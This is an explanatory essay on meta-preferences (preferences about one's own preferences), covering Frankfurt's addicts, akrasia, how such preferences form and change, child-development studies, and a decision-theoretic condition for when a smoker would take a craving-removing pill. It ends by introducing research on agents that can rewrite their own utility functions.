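# Meta-preferences, and why they can fail against strong urges

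## What is a preference about one's own preferences?

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. The second desire is a meta-preference because it is about the first. She can have this meta-preference for years and still smoke. Why this happens, and how much the meta-preference should count when it does, are questions for ethics, decision theory and the study of addiction.

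The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to a particular person or group and doesn't imply that X really is better. It is comparative because it ranks X against Y, whereas a desire can be for X alone. For example, a smoker may prefer smoking now to not smoking now, which is a first-order preference because it is between things in the world. She may also prefer not having the desire for cigarettes to having it, which is a meta-preference because it is about her own desires.

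It makes some difference what kinds of thing a preference can rank. Economists usually have people rank bundles of goods, and no bundle of goods contains the absence of a craving. Most philosophers have people rank propositions, and "I have no craving for cigarettes" is a proposition like any other, so the smoker can place it above or below its opposite. (Whether a single consistent ranking can hold both of her preferences is a further question, for which the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey used a notation of his own.)

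Decision theorists represent preferences by numbers, which they call utilities. If the smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, then 2 for smoking and 1 for abstaining represent her preference, and so do 50 and 3. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and thought people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists came to treat the preference as basic and the number as something they construct to fit it. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to give meaning to the gaps between the numbers as well as to their order, so that utilities can also represent how strong a preference is. A high utility still does not mean a lot of pleasure, since an addict may rank the drug above everything else on offer and hardly enjoy it.

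In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preferences by choices, with no reference to mental states. On that definition, the smoker's purchase of a packet shows what she prefers, and her wish to be rid of the craving counts only if she expresses it in some other choice. Most economists have not gone that far. Meta-preferences are easier to make sense of if a preference is a mental evaluation, which a person can have without acting on it.

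### Frankfurt's doctor and his three addicts

The standard philosophical account comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt wanted to know what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Animals have desires and make choices, and some appear to deliberate, but Frankfurt thought that only human beings also want to have or not have certain desires. His essay addresses a problem with one familiar view, that people act freely as long as nothing prevents them from doing what they want. By that standard, an addicted smoker who lights up is acting freely, however much she wishes she didn't want to smoke (Pomona College lecture notes).

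Frankfurt wrote about desires, which are not quite the same as preferences. Someone who wants to smoke may want to only weakly, may feel nothing at the prospect, may not know she has the desire, or may also want to refrain. Roughly, her desire amounts to a preference when it is stronger than her desire for the alternative. Frankfurt used "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. He distinguished this from her intention, because someone may firmly intend to refuse the next cigarette and then smoke it because her desire to smoke is stronger.

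A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. He therefore wants to have the craving. He wants a real desire, which would incline him to some extent to take the drug, and not only the sensations that go with it. But he does not want to take the drug. He may have no first-order desire for it at all, and he may sensibly make sure that he could not get any if the craving came.

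A second-order volition is the more specific desire that a particular desire be what moves a person to act. Frankfurt's example is a man who wants to be motivated by his desire to concentrate on his work. He must already have that desire, because he could not coherently want it to move him if he lacked it, but it may not prevail over his other desires when the time comes. The doctor has a second-order desire about the drug but no such volition, because he wants the craving not to move him to act.

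The smoker may want the craving to be gone, or she may be prepared to live with it as long as she always acts on her desire to refrain. If she quits and still feels the craving at every party but never gives in, her volition is satisfied. The meta-preference takes effect in either case, by changing the first-order preference or by changing the behaviour that preference would have produced.

Frankfurt used the volition to separate three drug addicts, all with the same physiological condition and all unable to resist the drug.

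The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. He tries everything he can think of, but the craving is always too strong. Frankfurt argued that because the addict sides with his desire to refrain, he can meaningfully say that the force that moves him is not his own and that he takes the drug against his will.

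Frankfurt used "wanton" for any creature with no second-order volitions, which he thought included all nonhuman animals that have desires, very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton need not be stupid or impulsive. A wanton addict may plan carefully how to get the drug, and he may even have a conflicting desire to refrain from it. But he does not care which desire prevails, so he cannot win or lose the struggle between them.

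The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving began to fade, he would try to bring it back. In Frankfurt's view, his will is not free because the craving would move him whether or not he approved of it. Even so, he takes the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

These two claims about the willing addict seem to conflict. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) traces the difficulty to two standards of free will in the essay. The stronger standard requires that a person could have had a different will, while the weaker requires only that she has the will she wants. The willing addict meets only the weaker one. The difference matters for meta-preferences in general, because a meta-preference can be satisfied without having any effect. If the willing addict stopped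 approving of his craving, he would still take the drug.

Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to the number of levels. A smoker may wish that she minded her smoking more than she does, which is a third-order desire. He also allowed that second-order desires may conflict. A smoker who wants to be free of the craving but also treasures it as part of who she is may have no volition on the matter until she settles that conflict. Critics, including Watson, have doubted that a desire gains authority by being of a higher order, but one can accept Frankfurt's distinctions without settling that dispute.

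### Akrasia, competing desires and failed meta-preferences

People who describe a smoker's trouble often confuse three conflicts. She may act against her own judgement, want two things that she cannot both have, or have a preference that she would prefer not to have. The unwilling addict probably has at least two of these conflicts at once, which makes him a poor case for telling them apart.

Philosophers call action against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out Donald Davidson's 1970 definition: a person acts akratically when she does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. The definition doesn't mention wishes about desires. J. L. Austin's example is a guest at a college dinner who calmly, and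 even with some finesse, gives in to temptation and takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert cut to give everyone one. If he is thoroughly glad that he loves ice cream, he is akratic but has no meta-preference against his desire.

Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who is low in spirits and well into a bottle of wine on the night before an early start. Sam tells a friend that it would be best to stop, that he is not stupid enough to think otherwise, and that he is drinking anyway. He does not mention wanting to lose his taste for wine. It is less clear whether Sam must also have a competing desire to stop. Philosophers who tie judgement closely to motivation would say that he has some desire to stop. Michael Stocker denied that the tie is so close, arguing that mood, energy and interest affect whether people are motivated to pursue what they value. If Stocker is right, a man as low as Sam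 might judge that stopping is best but have no desire to stop, which would be akrasia without conflicting desires.

Two first-order desires can also conflict without akrasia or a preference about either desire. A woman at a restaurant wants to go outside for a cigarette but also wants to stay in the warm with her friends. She decides that the company is worth more and stays. This is not akrasia, because she acted on her judgement, and she may never have asked herself whether she would like to be without either desire. Frankfurt's wanton addict has the same kind of conflict, since he wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he cannot resolve it by judgement as she did.

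A meta-preference can also conflict with a first-order preference when no other first-order preference does. The doctor who wants to crave the drug has no first-order desire to take it. He leaves it alone, as he thinks best, but would rather have the craving. A smoker, by contrast, may have a craving she would rather not have. She has an examination at noon and knows that she cannot concentrate without a cigarette, so she judges it best to smoke beforehand. She has no desire this morning to hold off, and she smokes. She is not akratic, because she does what she judges best, but her meta-preference has still failed.

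Akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, can occur even when a meta-preference takes effect. Suppose the same smoker judges it best to smoke before the examination, but throws the packet into a bin out of disgust at the craving. She has acted against her better judgement, but her meta-preference has prevailed. This is possible because a meta-preference need not be wise. Frankfurt said that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance, and that a person may form them capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake.

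It is also a mistake to treat every addict whose meta-preference fails as weak-willed. Davidson's definition of weakness of will requires a person to believe that she could do otherwise. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is helpless, and if he knows it, he does not meet that definition. R. M. Hare made a similar point about Medea, the heroine of Greek tragedy. He thought she was unable to resist her passions, so her conduct was no evidence of what she thought best. Better resolve might have helped Austin's guest, but it could not help an addict of the kind Frankfurt described.

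### What "she wants to quit" can mean

In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a short talk from June 2020 on how software might learn what people want, Charlie Steiner gave three possible meanings of the claim that a smoker wants to quit. It might mean that she would take a pill that stopped her from smoking, if offered one, or that she has certain feelings and ways of talking. Or it might mean that, if she were training a powerful AI system, she would try to change its code so that it did not count smoking among her real preferences. The third meaning also applies to people who act for her. She might, for example, tell a husband who does the shopping to ignore her requests for cigarettes. Steiner did not think these meanings shared an essence. He saw preferences as patterns in what people do and think, which others use to predict and describe them, and meta-preferences as some of those patterns.

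The choice of meaning matters because each has its own way of failing.

On the pill reading, the meta-preference is a readiness to act. If the smoker takes the pill and loses the desire to smoke, the meta-preference has fully taken effect. It fails if she would take such a pill but none exists, so she keeps smoking. Her refusal of a working pill is harder to classify, because she may never have had the meta-preference in this sense, or something else, such as a fear of side effects, may have outweighed it. The timing of the offer may also matter, since she might accept the pill at breakfast but refuse it while smoking.

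On the feelings-and-talk reading, a smoker wants to quit if she is ashamed of smoking, envies people who have stopped and keeps saying that she must stop too. She can be sincere in all of this and still crave and smoke cigarettes as much as before, in which case her meta-preference has failed to take effect. This meaning is the easiest to satisfy and to fake. Hare noticed that people sometimes say "I ought" and mean only that most people would say they ought. Likewise, a smoker who tells her doctor that she wants to quit may only be repeating what she thinks a smoker is supposed to say, in which case she has no meta-preference that could fail.

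On the instruction reading, a meta-preference's success depends partly on someone else. The smoker tells her husband not to buy her cigarettes, even if she begs. If he buys them, or she persuades him to on Friday evening, the instruction has failed. If he refuses and she smokes less as a result, the meta-preference has changed her behaviour, although she may want a cigarette as badly as ever.

A person can want to quit in some of these senses and not in others. A man who never mentions his smoking might take the pill at once, while a woman who talks about hers constantly might find reasons to decline it and still ask her husband to keep cigarettes out of the house. When researchers ask smokers whether they want to quit, they measure what smokers say, which is only indirect evidence of how many would take the pill.

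## How do people form preferences about their preferences?

People usually have a reason for wanting to be rid of a desire. A smoker may say that cigarettes leave her too breathless for football, that she doesn't want to be someone who needs them, that her children hate the smell, or that she felt wretched after the last one. Students who try to make themselves work have similar reasons. *Development of motivational self-regulation in childhood* (Trautner and Pinquart, 2025) reviews theories of how people change their own motivation. According to these theories, a bored student will try to become less bored only if she has a further reason to, because otherwise she could simply drop the task. That reason might be a larger goal, a personal value, a sense of what she ought to do, a social norm or an expected reward.

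A person may have several of these complaints at once, but they are worth separating because each would end under different conditions.

### Obstruction, ideals, disapproval and regret

The simplest reason to want different desires is that a current desire, or the lack of one, gets in the way of something else the person wants. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is too easily distracted at work and wants to want to work while he is there. This wish doesn't motivate him to work, so he puts himself through conditioning, which succeeds and keeps working for at least some time after the sessions end. If Hansel only cares about keeping his job, his meta-preference is a means to that end, and he would lose the meta-preference if he found a job where distraction did no harm.

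A meta-preference of this kind requires only ordinary reasoning about means and ends. The same reasoning can also lead someone to want to keep a desire he already has, as Pruss (2012) showed in *First and second order desires* with the example of a fear of dogs. Someone who wants to keep away from unsecured dogs has a reason to avoid anything likely to bring him near one, such as walking to work. Losing his fear would also bring him near dogs, because he would stop avoiding them. His desire to avoid dogs therefore gives him a reason to keep that desire. An addict could reason in the same way that if treatment removed her craving, she would stop getting the drug she wants. Her craving therefore gives her some reason to refuse treatment, which her other ends have to outweigh if she is to accept it.

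A desire can also conflict with a person's ideal of who they want to be. A man may dislike exercise and dislike that about himself. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, gave the example of someone who enjoys a film and wishes he didn't, which they called a guilty pleasure. The film may take two hours of his time and do him no other harm, so his complaint need not be about consequences, and a shorter or cheaper film would not resolve it. Ashton and Franklin added that someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it in future. By contrast, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to become a person who enjoys them, because he feels he is missing out on mushroom dishes.

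Other people's disapproval can produce a meta-preference in two ways. A smoker whose colleagues sneer at her may want to lose the craving just to stop the sneering. In that case her meta-preference is a means, like Hansel's, and it should fade if she moves to an office full of smokers. Alternatively, she may come to share her colleagues' standard and feel guilty when she smokes alone. Her meta-preference would then survive the move, because it has become an ideal of her own, although she got it from them. (Some writers suspect that many addicts' professed wishes to quit are only talk.)

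Regret tends to lead to a meta-preference when a desire persists after a bad experience. In an experiment described below, Rostad and Pexman told children about Karen, who does not want any candy because the last time she ate some she had a stomach ache for two days. The experience has changed her first-order preference, so she doesn't need a meta-preference. Another character, Michelle, has the same memory but still wants the candy because her sister has brought home her favourite lollipops. If Michelle keeps eating lollipops and getting sick, she may come to wish that she didn't like them. People who regret acting on a desire usually conclude that it gets in the way of something else or conflicts with an ideal. They can be wrong about this, for example when a single bad evening puts someone off a pleasure that normally does her no harm.

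### The heroin addict and the man who wants not to be gay

Two fictional characters from an online discussion have meta-preferences that look alike but seem to deserve different treatment. Mimi is a heroin addict who spends much of her time wanting heroin. This upsets her, she wants not to want it, and she may go into rehabilitation to get rid of the desire. Larry is secretly gay and was raised to believe that homosexuality is disgusting and wrong. He is repelled whenever he notices his desire for his friend Ted, and he desperately wants not to have it.

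Mimi and Larry each have a first-order desire and a meta-preference against it. Yet we are inclined to side with Mimi's meta-preference and against Larry's. Heroin does not seem to be what Mimi really wants, while Larry seems to be a gay man whose upbringing has given him a wish that does not suit him. If that is right, we can't tell which of two conflicting desires to side with just by finding out which is higher-order.

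One commenter proposed that Larry differs from Mimi because his conflict depends on a mistaken belief. On this view, Larry probably has no basic desire not to be gay. He wants to do the right thing and mistakenly believes that being gay is incompatible with it. If he learned otherwise, his conflict would disappear, although he would want Ted as much as before. Mimi, by contrast, wants to be rid of her craving because it stops her from reaching other goals she values. The commenter thought she would be much less upset about craving an improved heroin that did not damage her health or sap her motivation to pursue other goals.

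Mimi's meta-preference also depends on a belief, namely that heroin is ruining her life. If it weren't, her wish to stop wanting heroin might fade. But her belief is true and Larry's, according to the commenter, is false, so better information would remove his meta-preference and not hers. This suggests that a meta-preference can be tested by checking whether the belief behind it is true.

The test works best for meta-preferences that are means to something else. Suppose a smoker wants to lose her taste for cigarettes because she thinks they cause her headaches. If her doctor finds that her glasses cause the headaches, she loses that reason. The doctor may also tell her something about her lungs that gives her a better reason. More information can therefore create a meta-preference as well as remove one.

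It is harder to apply the test to Larry than the commenter's diagnosis suggests. To call his belief false is to take a side on a moral question, and someone who shared the views of Larry's parents would say that better information should strengthen his wish. The commenter did take a side, arguing that consensual sex and love are good unless they seriously interfere with some other important goal. That seems right to most people who discuss the case, but it is a moral premise, and Larry could not check it as the smoker can check the cause of her headaches. (If his belief rests on a further belief about what God wants, he has a question of fact to ask as well, although not one that is easy to settle.)

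Larry might also have a reason that would remain after his mistaken belief was corrected. The same commenter granted that if Larry lived where there were very few gay or bisexual men and could not afford to move, he might sensibly want to become bisexual to have a better chance of finding a partner. His meta-preference would then rest on a true belief about his town. A wish may also persist after the belief that supported it is gone. From years of habit, Larry might still feel disgust at his desire, and want to be without it, long after he had stopped thinking it wrong.

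An ideal that someone holds for its own sake may not rest on any factual belief. For example, a man who wishes he didn't enjoy a certain film may already know everything about the film and himself. Better information wouldn't change his meta-preference, but only because that preference doesn't depend on a factual belief. So when a meta-preference survives better information, this is stronger evidence in its favour if some fact could have overturned it.

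### Stanovich on criticising one's own desires

The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011), described meta-preferences as a way for people to criticise their desires. He started with the common experience of feeling alienated from one's own choices. Some of his examples involve weakness of will, such as ordering a dessert an hour after pledging not to. In another, which does not, a person who has spent a lifetime supporting diversity and inclusion recoils at the sight of a disfigured face and is dismayed at having done so. In Stanovich's account, people can feel this alienation because slow, deliberate thinking lets them represent and evaluate their own mental states. They can picture a better set of preferences than the one they have, perhaps based on what would be good for them over their whole lives, and compare the two.

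The smoker who makes this comparison finds that she would prefer to prefer not to smoke. Stanovich thought that this second-order preference could then compete with her first-order preference as a motive. He used the philosopher Robert Nozick's term "rational integration" for agreement between the two levels, which she lacks. Trying to reach agreement can unsettle her first-order preferences, so that they vary more with how the options are presented. A bee has no second-order preferences to put pressure on its first-order ones. Stanovich gave this as one reason for saying that humans are often less rational than bees, if being rational means making choices that satisfy the axioms of utility theory.

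People can also judge whether they endorse a meta-preference, and this third-order judgement can affect whether they act on it or give it up. In Stanovich's example, John smokes but would prefer not to want to. If he reflects and finds that he values his wish to be a non-smoker more than he values smoking, his third-order judgement ratifies the wish. He is then under more pressure to join a programme for quitting, see his doctor or keep out of smoky bars. If he finds that he values smoking more, he probably won't take any strong steps, and over time he may stop wishing to be a non-smoker. All three levels would then agree, and John would be a contented smoker. Agreement between levels therefore doesn't guarantee that the meta-preference has taken effect, since John can also reach it by dropping the meta-preference.

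Stanovich did not think that the highest-level preference was always right. He compared evaluating one's own preferences to the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing a boat at sea. They have to stand on some planks while they replace others, and the plank they stand on may be the rotten one. Similarly, a person has to rely on some of her judgements while she criticises the rest. The higher-order judgement may be the bad one, because people absorb ideas from others that harm them personally, and nothing in Frankfurt's account prevents such an idea from shaping a second-order desire.

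Larry, for example, judges his attraction to Ted by a belief from his upbringing. He would do better to test that belief against his attraction and whatever he knows of happy gay couples. Neurath's image gives him a reason to examine each of his beliefs and desires in turn, though it doesn't settle in advance which to trust. He won't do this as long as he assumes that the desire must be at fault.

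People who can criticise their desires do not always do so. In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), Stanovich separated the mental abilities needed to form a second-order preference from the motive to form one. Frankfurt's wanton addict could have the abilities but lack the motive.

### When do children first have meta-preferences?

Frankfurt counted very young children as wantons but did not say when they stop being wantons. Developmental psychologists have studied several abilities a child would need to have a meta-preference against a desire, and these seem to develop at different ages.

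One is understanding that a person can want and not want the same thing. Rostad and Pexman (2015), in *Preschool-aged children recognize ambivalence*, read stories like Michelle's to 20 four-year-olds and 20 five-year-olds and asked them to show what a puppet was thinking by placing pictures in a thought bubble. For Michelle's story, a child had to choose both the picture for wanting candy and the picture for not wanting it, and no others. Most of the five-year-olds could do this. Of the four-year-olds, eight were right every time, ten were never right, and two were right half the time. In an earlier experiment with longer and more complicated questions, only 13 per cent of four-year-olds' answers to such stories were correct, so the age at which children seem to understand depends partly on how the experimenter asks.

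Children of five or six can also think one choice is better but make the other. Nisan and Koriat (1977), in *Children's Actual Choices and Their Conception of the Wise Choice*, offered 162 children in Jerusalem kindergartens one candy now or two the next day. They also asked each child what another child, described as smart or stupid, had chosen. Among answers to the first question, 49 per cent of children chose to wait, and 79 per cent said the smart child had waited. The figure for the stupid child was 49 per cent, so the children were not simply assuming that other people are more patient than they are.

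Perhaps the children thought a smart child was one who does what adults like. To address this, Nisan and Koriat asked another 46 children which choice would be worthwhile for someone else, using a Hebrew word that clearly meant the more profitable choice. About 70 per cent said waiting, but only 26 per cent waited themselves. All twenty children whose two answers differed took one candy now while saying it was better to wait.

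These children acted against their judgement about what would benefit them, which is close to akrasia. Nobody asked them whether they wished they wanted the candy less, so the experiment does not show that they had a meta-preference.

Younger children do disapprove of other people's desires. *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (Starmans and Bloom, 2016) reports four experiments on how people judge two characters who both do the right thing, one of them after overcoming a temptation to do wrong. In the first, both keep a promise to tidy up, but one is tempted to break it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*, 78 per cent of 65 children aged three to five gave a prize to the character who felt no temptation, while 69 per cent of 61 adults gave it to the one who struggled. In later experiments,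 children up to age eight also thought the untempted character better.

A four-year-old can already treat a bad desire as a fault, even when nobody acts on it. If she applied this standard to herself, she would have a meta-preference that comes from an ideal. It would be a strict one, because resisting the desire would not satisfy her. Adults who admire the struggle against temptation have less reason to want the temptation gone. However, Starmans suspected that young children seldom feel a desire to be good and a desire to be bad at the same time. If so, they may rarely have reason to apply the standard to themselves.

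Children come closest to acting on a meta-preference when they try to change their own motivation. Trautner and Pinquart reported that six-year-olds suggest removing distractions as a way to feel more like working, and can explain why it would help. They also suggest promising oneself a reward, but ten-year-olds, unlike six-year-olds, can give an adequate psychological reason for it. Three-year-olds still have trouble keeping a larger goal in mind while pursuing a smaller one, and a child would need to do this to object to a desire because it obstructs something more important. Most research of this kind has been on adolescents and adults, and Trautner and Pinquart presented their account of childhood as tentative. Many children plausibly have meta-preferences by the early school years, but none of these experiments asked children directly whether they would like to want something else.

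### Are meta-preferences steadier than preferences?

Writers who want to give meta-preferences special weight often assume that they are more stable than ordinary preferences. Ashton and Franklin claimed this, citing the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's book on choosing for changing selves. They gave the example that passing a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants to eat right now but will not change her wish to be healthy.

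The example is believable, but it compares a momentary appetite with a general aim. It would be fairer to compare a smoker's taste for cigarettes with her wish to lose that taste. She may have wanted cigarettes every day for thirty years but wanted to stop wanting them only each January. In that case, her first-order preference is much steadier than her wish to change it. Ashton and Franklin offered no measurements of steadiness, which would require tracking both preferences in the same people over time.

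A later experiment by Nisan and Koriat (1984) offers a little indirect support. Children who switched from the immediate reward to the larger, delayed one tended to keep their new choice three weeks later, while those who switched the other way were more likely to go back. If the choice to wait reflects what children judge wise, as the 1977 results suggest, then the choices that agreed with their judgement were more likely to last. But the experiment tested children's choices between rewards over a few weeks, and a wish to be free of a long addiction may work quite differently.

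Many meta-preferences are conditional, so some apparent changes of meta-preference are really changes in the facts. A campaigner may want to stay devoted to her cause unless putting it into practice leads to disaster. If disaster comes and she wants to lose her devotion, she has changed her mind about the cause but is still following the same rule. The conditions can also be less admirable, as when people want to keep a belief, whatever the evidence, until their friends give it up. How much to include in the condition is partly a matter of taste, since "I want to keep my love of chocolate" and "I want to love whatever is delicious" may amount to the same thing as long as chocolate is delicious.

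Larry's wish to be rid of his attraction to men may be conditional in this way, applying only if the attraction is wrong. If so, learning that it is not wrong would satisfy him without changing his standards. People can also put conditions on how a preference changes. Ashton and Franklin pointed out that people generally welcome changes they bring about themselves through learning or experience, but not the same changes when someone else manipulates them. A smoker might be delighted to lose her craving through therapy but furious to find that her husband had secretly arranged the change.

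Other changes are more fundamental. Ashton and Franklin accepted that chronic illness can alter a person's meta-preferences, and they counted it among what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. A keen runner who becomes ill may stop wishing she were more driven and start wishing she were content with less. If she had never thought about illness before, it would be a stretch to say she had always wanted to be driven on condition that she stayed well.

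The economist Jan Schnellenbach (2018), in *Evolving hierarchical preferences and behavioral economic policies*, made the more general case against a fixed hierarchy. In the standard picture, a person has stable higher-order preferences, which contain her basic purposes and values, and lower-order preferences, which guide her everyday choices. Schnellenbach argued that the higher-order preferences may also be unstable, changing with experience, and that they suffer from the same failures of rationality as ordinary preferences. A defender of the standard picture could reply with a model he cited by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977), in which people's basic preferences stay fixed and only their preferences among goods change, as they learn which goods serve the basic ones. That may describe the smoker who misjudged the cause of her headaches, but it fits the runner less well,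 because she seems to have changed her view of what a good life is, and her view of how to get one changed only as a result.

Schnellenbach also argued that a person's higher-order preferences may conflict with each other because she arrived at them by different kinds of reasoning. For example, a smoker may have concluded from medical advice that she would be better off without the craving. She may also have decided at twenty, influenced by her friends, that she never wanted to become someone who worries about her health. Both are preferences about which preferences to have, and she formed each without checking it against the other.

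## How strong must a meta-preference be to change the preference it is about?

A smoker who wants to be rid of her craving usually has to act, for example by taking a pill, starting treatment or moving out of a flat full of smokers. She decides whether to do so based on what she wants at the time, which includes cigarettes. Like the fear of dogs in Pruss's example, her craving gives her a reason to keep it. Her wish to lose it, together with whatever else she would gain, has to outweigh that reason and the trouble of making the change.

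### The strength condition

Suppose that a pill would remove the craving for good. Four quantities matter to the smoker's decision, all on one scale of utility and all measured by her present preferences:

- M is the value to her of being rid of the craving for its own sake.
- G is the gain to her other ends, such as her health, her savings and her football.
- S is the satisfaction she would give up by no longer wanting and smoking cigarettes.
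- c is the cost of making the change, including the price of the pill, its side effects and the effort of getting it.

If she leaves things as they are, she keeps S. If she takes the pill, she gets M and G but pays c. She therefore takes it only if M + G − c is greater than S, or in other words only if

M + G > S + c.

This is the strength condition. It doesn't require the meta-preference to be stronger than the preference it is about, since G may make up the difference. Even a large M may be insufficient if the change is too difficult.

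The condition assumes that she judges the pill by her present preferences, including the craving, rather than those she would have after taking it. *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (Duncan MacIntosh, 1993) defends this assumption with the example of a man who wants to spend all his money on films but knows that at fifty he will wish he had bought a house. Choosing by both preferences at once would require him to rank films above the house and the house above films, and nobody can act on such a ranking. He can take his later wish into account only if he cares now about what he will want then. Likewise, the smoker's future relief at being free of cigarettes counts only as much as she cares about it now.

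If she wants to lose the craving because smoking leaves her breathless at football, that benefit belongs in G, and adding it to M as well would count it twice and make the pill look better than it is. To find M, she can imagine that cigarettes were harmless, free and socially acceptable, and ask what she would still give to stop wanting them. Hansel's M is zero if he only cares about keeping his job. M contains nearly all the benefit for the man whose guilty pleasure is a film.

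Let M be 3, G be 4 and c be 2. The smoking she would give up is worth 4 to the smoker when she is calm and 10 during a craving.

| | Cool state | Craving state |
|---|---|---|
| M + G | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| S + c | 4 + 2 = 6 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Does she take the pill? | Yes | No |

Her meta-preference is equally strong in both states, and only S differs. With these numbers she takes the pill whenever S is below 5, so the outcome depends on when someone offers it to her. In the cool state, her meta-preference is decisive even though M is smaller than S, because without it she would compare 4 with 6 and refuse.

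The margin in the cool state is narrow, and doubt about whether the pill works can remove it. If the pill works with probability p, her expected gain is p(M + G − S), or 3p, but she loses 2 whether it works or not. So she should take it only if p is more than two thirds. A pill that works half the time would not be worth taking, even though she sincerely wants it to work.

### What does she gain by refusing one cigarette?

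Now suppose there is no pill, and the smoker can only refuse the cigarette in her hand. If refusing leaves her craving unchanged, she gets none of M and only the small part of G that comes from smoking one cigarette fewer. She also gives up the cigarette when she most wants it.

For example, the cigarette might be worth 0.5 to her at that moment, while skipping it adds 0.01 to her health and savings. She smokes it, and she would smoke it whether M were 3 or 3,000. The next cigarette presents her with the same choice. She can therefore smoke every time, although she would give almost anything to be without the craving, because skipping any one cigarette would not remove it.

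The calculation changes if refusing does more than this. A refusal might weaken the craving slightly and so bring her closer to M, or she might treat it as one of a long series that would together earn most of G. She might also want the craving not to move her (a second-order volition). Each refusal would then give her something she wants for its own sake. The value of not acting on the craving is separate from M, though, and it has to exceed 0.49 to make her refuse this cigarette.

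### Does losing a craving cost her anything?

The condition counts S as a loss, but people do not always lose something when they lose a desire. Parfit (1984) pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. In his example, he wants to swim when the moon rises, but perhaps only if he still wants to then. If by then he would rather stay indoors, he has missed nothing. Other desires do not depend on whether he will still have them. After talking to a stranger on a train, he may strongly want her to succeed in life, although he knows that they will never meet again and that he will soon stop thinking about her.

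If the smoker's craving is like the wish to swim, she wants tonight's cigarette only if she still wants it tonight. A pill that removes the craving this afternoon then takes nothing from her, so S is 0. M + G is still 7, which exceeds the cost of 2, so she takes the pill. She would take it even in the middle of a violent craving. The stronger the craving, the worse it would be to have it and not smoke, but the pill would spare her that as surely as a cigarette would.

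Parfit said in this passage that many of the desires we expect to satisfy us if fulfilled, or distress us if not, are conditional in this way. He did not discuss cravings, but a craving seems to be a good candidate insofar as the smoker wants relief. She may also love the first cigarette of the day with her coffee, and think it would be a loss to stop enjoying it, even though she wouldn't miss it afterwards. If 8 of the 10 units in her craving are a wish for relief and 2 are enjoyment that she wants to keep, S is really 2. She then compares 7 with 4 and takes the pill. With these numbers, she refuses it only if the part she wants to keep is worth at least 5.

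Another of Parfit's cases shows why it matters whether we add up desires over time. Someone proposes to inject you with an addictive drug and supply you with it for life. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, although you would be in great pain if you had to wait more than an hour. You would mildly prefer not to be an addict. If the quality of your life depends on the total of your satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the addiction improves it, because a strong desire satisfied every morning outweighs a mild one left unsatisfied.

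Parfit found this conclusion implausible and thought it better to consider only a person's global preferences, which are about her whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. S grows with every morning on the additive view, so a meta-preference will rarely exceed it. The global view leaves out the morning desires, so there may be almost nothing for a meta-preference to outweigh. Parfit was asking what would be good for the addict, not what she would do, but a smoker who wants to estimate S also has to decide whether to add up her desires for all the cigarettes to come.

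A meta-preference against a desire is not enough to set S to zero. Parfit rejected the simpler rule of ignoring any desire that its owner would rather not have, because it gives the wrong result for pain. Someone in agony intensely wants not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, since without it the state would not be painful. If we ignored such desires, agony could not be bad for him.

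### Is the condition a tautology?

Whether the strength condition could ever turn out false depends on how we measure strength. MacIntosh wrote that to prefer something is just to be inclined to choose it, or an action that makes it more likely. This is close to Samuelson's definition of preferences by choices. In a working paper on welfare, Bernheim also relies on that definition for people whose choices pass a consistency test.

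On this definition, if a smoker refuses the pill, M + G did not exceed S + c. If she takes it the next morning, M + G came to exceed S + c overnight. Nothing she does could disprove the condition, because it means only that she chooses what she chooses. It also cannot explain her refusal, since the refusal is the only evidence for the numbers.

The condition becomes an empirical claim if strength means her considered judgement of what each outcome is worth. We could then ask her for the four values and watch what she does. Suppose she judges that the pill is better by 7 to 6, but leaves it on the kitchen table and smokes for another year. This would show that a larger M + G is not enough to make her act. It would still be consistent with the condition, which is only that she won't act unless M + G is larger. Someone who took the pill in a fit of disgust, while judging that she had more to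 lose than to gain, would be a counterexample.

Choices can also serve as evidence without making the condition empty, as long as they don't include the choice it predicts. A researcher might estimate S from what the smoker pays for cigarettes, and M from what she would pay to lose some other craving that did her no harm. The prediction about the pill could then be wrong, for example if the values don't simply add up. If she hates her craving more the stronger it gets, M rises along with S, and the table above would overstate how much a craving weakens her resolve.

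Defining strength by judgement leaves open what makes people act on their judgements, so we can't conclude that a person will choose the option she judges better. But this definition allows for her failing to choose it, which the choice-based definition rules out.

### Agents that never want to change

Computer scientists have studied a purer version of the smoker's decision. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an artificial agent that can rewrite its own utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each course of events. The paper compares three ways the agent might evaluate such a change.

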